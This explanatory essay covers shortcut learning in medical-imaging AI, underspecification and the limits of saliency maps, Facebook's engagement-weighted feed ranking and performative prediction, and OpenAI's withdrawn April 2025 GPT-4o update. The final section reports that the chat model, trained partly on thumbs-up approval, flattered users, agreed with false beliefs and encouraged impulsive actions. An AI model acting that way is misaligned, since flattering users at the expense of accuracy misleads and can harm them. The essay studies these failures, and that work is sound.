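The reason lay in how common pneumonia was at each place. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed signs of it, compared with about 1% of NIH's. Imagine a model that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of other images that do. Counting ties as half,

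AUROC = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

In the combined data, *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about 0.20, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model could reach that without using any signs of pneumonia in the images. In Indiana the same rule would give every image the same score, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere, is called a shortcut. To test whether networks could use this shortcut, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, highlighted the corners of the images and the metal markers that technicians place there.

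That showed the networks could recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia models used that information. To test this, the researchers created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, the model did better on images from the training hospitals, whichever had the higher rate, but not on those from Indiana. Since only the rates had changed, this is strong evidence that the difference in rates caused the misleading improvement.

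The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Developers needed training images quickly, and many got images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections in equipment, labels or how patients stood then predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained models on such data. The models' AUROC was about 0.99 on new images from the same collections and fell to roughly 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

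The researchers used three methods to find out what the models relied on. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. A second type of network altered X-rays until they looked typical of the opposite diagnosis, and it changed these markers as well as the lungs. The researchers also edited images by hand, for instance by swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient, and the model's output changed. These edits are the strongest evidence because they change the suspected feature without changing the lungs.

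DeGrave and his colleagues also warned that a good result at a new hospital does not prove that a model is using signs of disease. Some shortcuts work at many hospitals. If staff everywhere tend to X-ray the sickest patients in bed, a model that detects that position will seem to detect the illness until a hospital changes its routine.

### Why the usual test cannot choose between models

In the pneumonia experiment, the shortcut raised the test score, so training was likely to favour it. The problem is harder to see when a shortcut and a true sign of disease work equally well on the available data. Many different models then fit the data and pass the same tests but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

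Researchers trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance details of training such as the starting weights. Fifty image-recognition models had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied many times more on pixelated versions of the pictures. Ten models that graded eye disease from photographs also differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. These are stress tests, which deliberately change something a model should be able to handle.

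The group also studied models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Models that performed similarly in ordinary testing responded differently when the researchers altered the time of day and the laboratory tests in the records. These two kinds of data, like the orders in the sepsis study, partly reflect how a hospital works.

A held-out test, which uses examples set aside before training, cannot detect the difference. For a model *f*, such a test estimates the average error on data from the original source, *P*:

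*R*ₚ(*f*) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼ₚ [ error( *f*(*x*), *y* ) ]

If two models have the same *R*ₚ, a larger test only shows more precisely that they are tied. A new hospital needs to know their error on its own data, *Q*, and the test contains none of that data.

Suppose that at one hospital a shadow on the lung gives the right diagnosis in 95% of X-rays, and so does a marker that technicians mostly use for very sick patients. One model relies on the shadow and the other on the marker. Both score about 95% on a held-out test from that hospital, whether it has 300 images or 300,000. At a second hospital, technicians place markers on a random half of patients. The first model still scores 95% there, while the second scores 50%.

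Comparing the two models' answers at the first hospital would give some warning. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of the images (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), which shows that they work differently. But each model is right in half of those disagreements, so the builders cannot tell from the comparison which one to trust. To choose, they need images in which the shadow or the marker appears without the other, and they must know or guess that the marker matters before they can collect such images.

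### What heat maps can and cannot reveal

An obvious way to find an unsuspected shortcut is to ask which parts of an image affected the answer. The simplest heat maps calculate how much the output *f* would change if each pixel *x*ⱼ changed slightly:

importance of pixel *j* = | ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ |

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, but not what it has detected there. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model has found an infection, or that it is responding to the contrast setting of one hospital's machine. Some methods also produce maps that depend little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, erasing what the model had learned. Some methods produced nearly the same map as before, although others changed as they should.

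In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods can reveal shortcuts that investigators don't already suspect, which is the task for which investigators most need them. They added artificial shortcuts, including a small text tag, a stripe and a blurred background, to collections of X-rays and dog photographs. They then trained some models that demonstrably relied on these shortcuts and others that did not, so they knew whether an explanation method should find a shortcut in each model.

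Researchers tried heat maps, methods that test for a concept named by the user, and methods that find the training examples most responsible for an answer. Some heat maps picked out a visible tag when the image contained one and the investigator knew to look for it. On ordinary images without the tag, the maps for affected models looked much like those for sound models, so an investigator would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A blurred background was harder still to detect, because it has no particular place in the image for a map to highlight. The methods that test for a concept have a more basic limitation, because the user must already have thought of the concept.

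The heat maps also produced false alarms, appearing to show that a model depended on a shortcut when it did not. A suspicious map is therefore a reason to run an experiment, as DeGrave and his colleagues did when they exchanged the markers. Unlike the investigators in Adebayo's scenario, they already knew from the poor results at other hospitals that something was wrong.

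## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

A model that ranks posts on social media influences the posts people write next, because publishers, politicians and ordinary users notice what reaches an audience and make more of it. The best-documented case is Facebook's News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users see when they open the site. In January 2018 the company changed the feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

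Most of the evidence comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US authorities in 2021 and that journalists then obtained. They record what employees measured and argued about, but they are only a selection of the company's internal documents, and some contain only one employee's opinion.

### What Facebook wanted and how it set the weights

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that the feed would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. This would leave less room for posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

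The company had a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that employees feared users might eventually leave. Counting interactions served both aims only as long as more interaction also meant better interaction.

Nobody can record how meaningful an exchange is, so Facebook gave points to things it could record. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the values for the first half of 2018, which include these:

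| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant containing at least five different words or word fragments. Messages and reshares also counted as significant if they contained a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

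In simplified form, a post's score for one user is the sum, over each kind of interaction *k*, of its points *w*ₖ times the predicted probability *p*ₖ that the interaction will happen:

score = Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ

Two invented posts illustrate the scoring, which multiplies the predicted probability of each response by its points: 1 for a like, 5 for an angry reaction and 30 for a long comment. A holiday photo with a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. An attack on a politician with a 5% chance of a like, a 6% chance of an angry reaction and a 5% chance of a long comment scores 0.05 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.85. The attack ranks higher although the user is far less likely to like it. The formula doesn't distinguish furious comments from kind ones, so a long comment of either kind earns 30 points.

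The team built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used earlier experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received more likes or comments. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook also ran three tests on some users before launch. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out that the document describing this work mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments, so Facebook apparently didn't ask people which comments they valued.

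At least one employee warned that the emoji weights, which dated from 2017, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait by favouring "controversial" posts, and a colleague replied that this was possible (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*).

### What employees found afterwards

The change worked on most of the measures Facebook tracked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. The accounts conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that it declined, as Facebook had predicted, but Metz quotes a research note from November 2019 according to which MSI increased the time users spent looking at their feeds. Survey results were less favourable, with many users telling Facebook in the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

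That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One list about white people's supposed faults had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising it or arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had its own interest in the matter, since its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that other popular publishers had the same problem. This correlation doesn't show that the ranking was the cause, because shocking news might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

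Political parties described the same incentive. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had estimated that the change raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. These accounts are useful evidence about the mechanism because the people writing the posts were explaining why they wrote them, though a party has reason to blame a platform for its own tone.

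In 2019, data scientists also found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Other researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. A formula that rewarded angry reactions and reshares would therefore tend to favour such posts, but measuring how much difference it made required changing the formula.

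### Changing the weights

One of the changes was to reduce a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that doing this for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the side-effects of MSI, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test. According to her memo, though, he would not launch the extension if it came with "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

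An undated internal Facebook post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, sets out a more thorough test, a month-long comparison of three changes: slowing posts that moved quickly down a chain of reshares, demoting posts that had already passed through two or more reshares, and removing downstream MSI for shares of all content. In most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States, 3% of users would get one of the changes and 1% would keep the ordinary feed for comparison. None of the changes required software to recognise harmful posts, which Facebook's classifiers often failed to do in those countries. In the comments, an employee asked whether the link between long reshare chains and misinformation, measured only in the US, would hold elsewhere. A colleague pointed to analyses for India and Indonesia and said the experiment would provide better data.

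Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions in steps. In 2018 it cut all emoji reactions from five points to four. In 2019 it considered weighting emotions differently but decided against it. In 2020 it cut all emoji reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

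This resembles an ablation, but the result is less certain because the September changes also removed the credit for single-character comments, which had counted for 15 likes each. Merrill and Oremus do not say whether anyone tested the angry weight alone. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises their article for concentrating on anger when Facebook had raised the weight of all five new emoji. The totals partly support that criticism. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at equal weights "love" added about 26 times as many points. The angry weight could still matter a great deal for the minority of posts where angry reactions were concentrated.

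A separate fault weakened Facebook's attempts to limit the spread of bad posts. The system demoted a suspect post by reducing its score, for example by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number reached a billion, and these could still appear at the top of a feed after their scores were halved.

### How the feed changes its own data

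Testing a feed change on a few per cent of users has little effect on what creators post. If 1% of Polish users get a gentler feed, a Polish political party still writes for the other 99%. When the feed changes for everyone, creators learn which posts now succeed and make more like them, and the ranker is then trained on people's reactions to those posts. Peretti described the effect on creators in his complaint to Facebook, writing that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

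Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this kind of loop a mathematical form. An ordinary test estimates a model's average error on data from a fixed source. In their version the source depends on the model. Let *θ* be the weights of the model in use, *D*(*θ*) the distribution of data that results from using it, *Z* an example drawn from that distribution, and ℓ the error. The performative risk is

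PR(*θ*) = E [ ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) ], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Changing *θ* now has two effects: it alters the model's answers and it alters the world in which those answers are judged. Builders usually respond by retraining. Each new model minimises the error on the data that the previous one produced:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises E [ ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) ], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A loan example with invented numbers, adapted from one of theirs, shows where this can lead. At the normal interest rate, 70% of a group of risky borrowers would default. The bank charges more when its model predicts a default risk above 50%, and the higher rate adds two points to the real risk for every ten points of predicted risk above that level. The first model predicts 70%, so the bank raises its rates and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predicted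 and actual rates both settle at 75%. The model is then perfectly calibrated against the records, although the bank's higher rates caused five of those 75 points.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error formula is suitably curved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If those conditions fail, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data also reach stability, however the data respond. Neither result implies that a stable model is good for users. A feed could be stable while showing very hostile content, as long as the ranker predicted reactions to it well.

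The same mathematics applies when a chat model is trained on its users' approval or when a model's outputs become training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects the second case to performative stability.

The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. On social media, however, past models also affect what publishers and political parties post. For example, a party that has hired people who are good at attack posts may keep them after the weights change back.

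As a toy example that includes this memory, suppose that 10% of posts are divisive and that each round of ranking, imitation and retraining multiplies the odds of a divisive post by 1.2. The odds are the divisive share divided by the rest, so they start at 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.111. After *t* rounds they are 0.111 × 1.2ᵗ, and the divisive share is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Rounds | Odds | Divisive share |
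|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.133 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.276 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.688 | 41% |

An A/B test that covered only the first round would show a rise of about two percentage points, which a company might reasonably accept in exchange for more comments, but after ten rounds the rise is 31 points. Nobody has measured such a factor for Facebook, and a real one would be unlikely to stay constant, because some users would leave, some creators would refuse to join in, and engineers would change the weights.

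### Does ranking make people more hostile?

Facebook did not deny changing the weights, but it denied that they explained the divisions in society. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in autumn 2021, it argued that polarisation in the United States had been rising for decades before social media existed and had fallen in several countries where many people use it. Polarising content also circulates on messaging services that have no ranking. The company said in the memo that research on well-being had driven the 2018 change and that it had refined the change since.

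These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but they do not address the narrower claim that the new weights made the feed, and the posts written for it, more hostile. Even according to the memo, the change made users more likely to come across extreme posts from a relative or an old classmate.

Researchers can isolate a ranker's effect by comparing what it selects with what the same person would have seen without it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated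 all the tweets, with the two sets mixed together in random order.

The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
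| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, as rated by the reader | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. In Twitter's experiments, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

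The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new feed dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference instead of engagement would have replaced one side-effect with another, at least with such a small pool of tweets to choose from.

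This is strong evidence about what Twitter's ranker selected at that time, but weaker evidence about lasting attitudes, because participants reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, since a ranker influences whom people choose to follow. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee made the related argument that ranking hides dull posts, so people can add friends they hardly care about with almost no downside. Switching ranking off afterwards exposes them to a network they might never have built without it.

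Guess and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects by running experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. According to Milli and colleagues, the researchers found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' dislike of the opposing political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. The two studies are compatible, because a tweet can briefly make someone think worse of their opponents without changing their general opinion of them, and three months of a different feed may be too little to undo the effects of years of the old one.

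Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had temporarily altered its ranking during the experiments. The company's memo confirms that it took emergency measures before and after election day, such as limiting the reach of live videos that its systems predicted might concern the election, and that it kept some in place until February 2021. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the difference between a chronological feed and the ranked feed of those weeks. But if the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, we can learn less from the experiment about the ordinary feed.

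More recent experiments test alternatives to the chronological feed. Northwestern University (2026) describes one that compared a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed and a feed designed to show fewer toxic posts, fewer posts from extremely active users and more constructive discussion. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The enjoyment result is more informative because the feed was designed to reduce toxic content.

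It is less clear whether platforms would lose engagement by showing less toxic content. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports on a study that used a browser extension to estimate the effect of toxic posts and, as its title indicates, found that they increase engagement. Facebook's data scientists, by contrast, saw no loss of activity when the ranking stopped counting angry reactions. Both findings can be right, because setting one reaction's weight to zero removes far less toxic content than filtering it directly.

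All these experiments vary the feeds of individual users, but the most serious complaints are about how ranking changes what parties and publishers produce for everyone. Posts written for the engagement-based feed also reach people in the comparison group. If ranking makes politicians nastier, both groups see the nastier posts, so comparing the groups does not measure that effect. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiments and acknowledge that their own study has the same limitation.

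Comparing a country before and after the change avoids that problem, but other events in the same period can also affect the result. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. The period includes the launch of MSI, but it began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could have raised the number of insults under any ranking. There is no comparison group that went through the clashes but kept the old feed.

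Facebook's engineers knew the weight of an angry reaction and could see how changing it affected users' feeds, but the effect on Spanish or Polish politics remained disputed. A better test would randomly assign different weights to whole countries, or to other groups whose members mostly talk among themselves, and follow them for years. Facebook did change its ranking in some countries before others, but it did not choose them at random. It demoted long reshare chains in places such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia because they were already in crisis, so comparing them with calmer countries would mix the effect of the ranking with that of the crisis. The feed also keeps changing during any long study. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents one such shift, so even a perfect experiment from 2020 would describe a feed that people no longer use.

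## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Facebook's feed ranked posts by the reactions they were likely to get. A developer can similarly train a chat model by rewarding answers that users approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that relied partly on such approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

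Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming what a user believes even when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. According to OpenAI, the April model went beyond flattery and false agreement by also validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

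### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the update's aim as a default personality that felt "more intuitive and effective". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May 2025 and contains most of the technical detail. The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Engineers had tested these changes separately before combining them in one model.

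The change to user feedback added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning already used reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the trained model.

OpenAI has not published its formula. The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum, in which *r*ₖ is the score that signal *k* gives to an answer and *w*ₖ is its weight:

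total reward = Σₖ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model produces a candid answer and a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on thumbs-up data scores them 0.4 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how two harmless-looking changes can reverse which answer scores higher.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs-up signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
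|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Adding the thumbs-up signal alone leaves the candid answer with the higher score, and so does only reducing the weight of the main signal. Making both changes gives the flattering answer the higher score, so training makes answers like it more likely.

### What the checks before release showed

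*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The winner was a version that staff came to call HH. The table combines this account with OpenAI's.

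| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Testing by hand ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some said it felt slightly off |

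None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also had evaluations for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but mostly used them to track progress rather than to block a launch.

The A/B test was also weak because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and the update had already rewarded answers that resembled those with a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would do well in both training and the test, just as the hospital risk score did well when evaluators checked it against cost. A later study in Science, summarised in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, found that people consistently preferred sycophantic models, even though a single exchange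 with one made them less willing to apologise after a conflict.

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the employees' version makes the problem sound much better understood.

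OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, even though a few expert testers were uneasy about it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The other checks did not measure what the testers had noticed, so good results on those checks were not evidence against the testers' concerns.

### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came quickly, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

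The previous version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not go back to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman had begun receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

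The changes in the April update can explain only why the flattery got worse. Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but the April version was in general use for only about four days, so it may not account for all of this harm.

### The proposed cause and the evidence for it

OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second explanation, which it called an "early assessment", was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have helped make the model more sycophantic when combined with the others. It believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy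 worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This account may summarize the same explanation, or it may reflect further work at OpenAI.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an ablation, and the company appears never to have published one. Outsiders have not seen a sycophancy score for a version of HH without the thumbs signal, or for the old model with only that signal added. The rollback removed every change at once, so it shows that the update caused the problem but not which changes were responsible. The claim that each change looked beneficial individually is little evidence about flattery, because the launch evaluations did not measure it. One of the changes could have caused most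 of the problem on its own.

Other research makes the proposed mechanism plausible. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for how training on a learned reward changes the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief. Let *p* be the rate before training, *r* the reward for an answer, and β how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(β*r*) over the answers that agree with the user, and *m*₀ the average over those that don't. In an idealised form of training,

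new rate = *p* *m*₁ / ( *p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀ )

If the model agreed 20% of the time before training and *m*₁ is twice *m*₀, training raises the rate to 0.4/1.2, or 33%. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the rate rises to just 2%. If *m*₁ is smaller than *m*₀, training reduces sycophancy.

The researchers tested how often reward models, which are programs trained to predict human preferences, give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the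 one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Thumbs-up data comes from such people, but the researchers didn't have OpenAI's reward signals.

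A study by Meta gives reasons to doubt that models learn flattery simply because people like it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three public collections of human preferences between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap of 8.6 points was similar in a second collection (10.6) but only 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

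The results are less reassuring for Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble people clicking a thumbs-up button. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points there and −2.3 in the third collection. Some ways of collecting people's opinions therefore favour flattery on some subjects, though people do not always prefer it. The study examined preferences but did not train models on them.

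Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from what a model knows about its user. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April episode. This gives some support to the developer Simon Willison, who suspected ChatGPT's memory feature. But the experiment used synthetic profiles, and OpenAI has not published what its memory change did, so memory remains only a possible contributor. In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data in this way before, after collecting it for years.

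### Why combined changes are hard to diagnose

If the changes interacted, OpenAI's engineers would have faced a difficult problem even with full access to the model. Suppose a team makes two changes, A and B, and measures flattery on a fixed set of questions.

| Version | Flattery score |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 5 |
| A only | 6 |
| B only | 6 |
| Both | 20 |

Before launch, each change adds one point on its own, so the team might expect the two together to score about 7. The other 13 of the 20 points come from their interaction (20 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 13).

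After launch, an engineer who removes A sees the score fall from 20 to 6 and concludes that A caused 14 of the 15 extra points. A colleague who removes B concludes the same about B. Either removal nearly fixes the problem, but the two estimates add up to 28 points, when the score rose by only 15. If the team runs only one of these experiments, it will blame a single change. The report that OpenAI found one "culprit" is therefore compatible with the company's view that several changes acted together.

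The Shapley method, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the rise fairly. It averages each change's contribution over every order in which the team could have added the changes. If A comes first it adds 1 point, and if it comes second it adds 14, so its share is (1 + 14)/2 = 7.5. B's share is also 7.5, and together they account for the full 15. For *n* changes, with *v*(*S*) as the score when the model has only the changes in set *S*, the share of change *i* is

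φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

These shares add up correctly, but they may not show how much of the problem removing one change would fix. If A and B each added 7.5 points independently, the four scores would be 5, 12.5, 12.5 and 20, and the Shapley shares would again be 7.5 each, but removing one change would fix only half of the problem. The team needs the four scores to choose a repair.

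Two changes make four combinations, and each further change doubles the number, so ten changes make 1,024. Removing a line from a system prompt takes moments, but removing a reward signal means repeating that part of the training. Training also involves chance, so the team might need several runs of each combination to tell a real difference from noise. It could save work by testing only single changes and pairs, which for ten changes takes 56 versions including the original, or by sampling some of the possible orders. Testing only singles and pairs would miss an effect that appears only when three changes are combined, and sampling gives only estimates.

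### Was flattery foreseeable?

Critics of OpenAI could point to several years of warnings. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. Shapira and colleagues cite 2022 work by Perez and others as evidence that language models are sycophantic and that larger models tend to be more so. They also cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and others that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

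OpenAI writes that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. Its defence is that the update looked fine on the measures it had. That reasonably excuses failing to predict the size of the effect, since the later research suggests that rewarding approval can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the questions and on who rates the answers. It is a weaker defence of releasing the update without a test for sycophancy, because the company knew the risk, was adding a reward that could increase it, and could have built such a test, as a competitor had done three years earlier.

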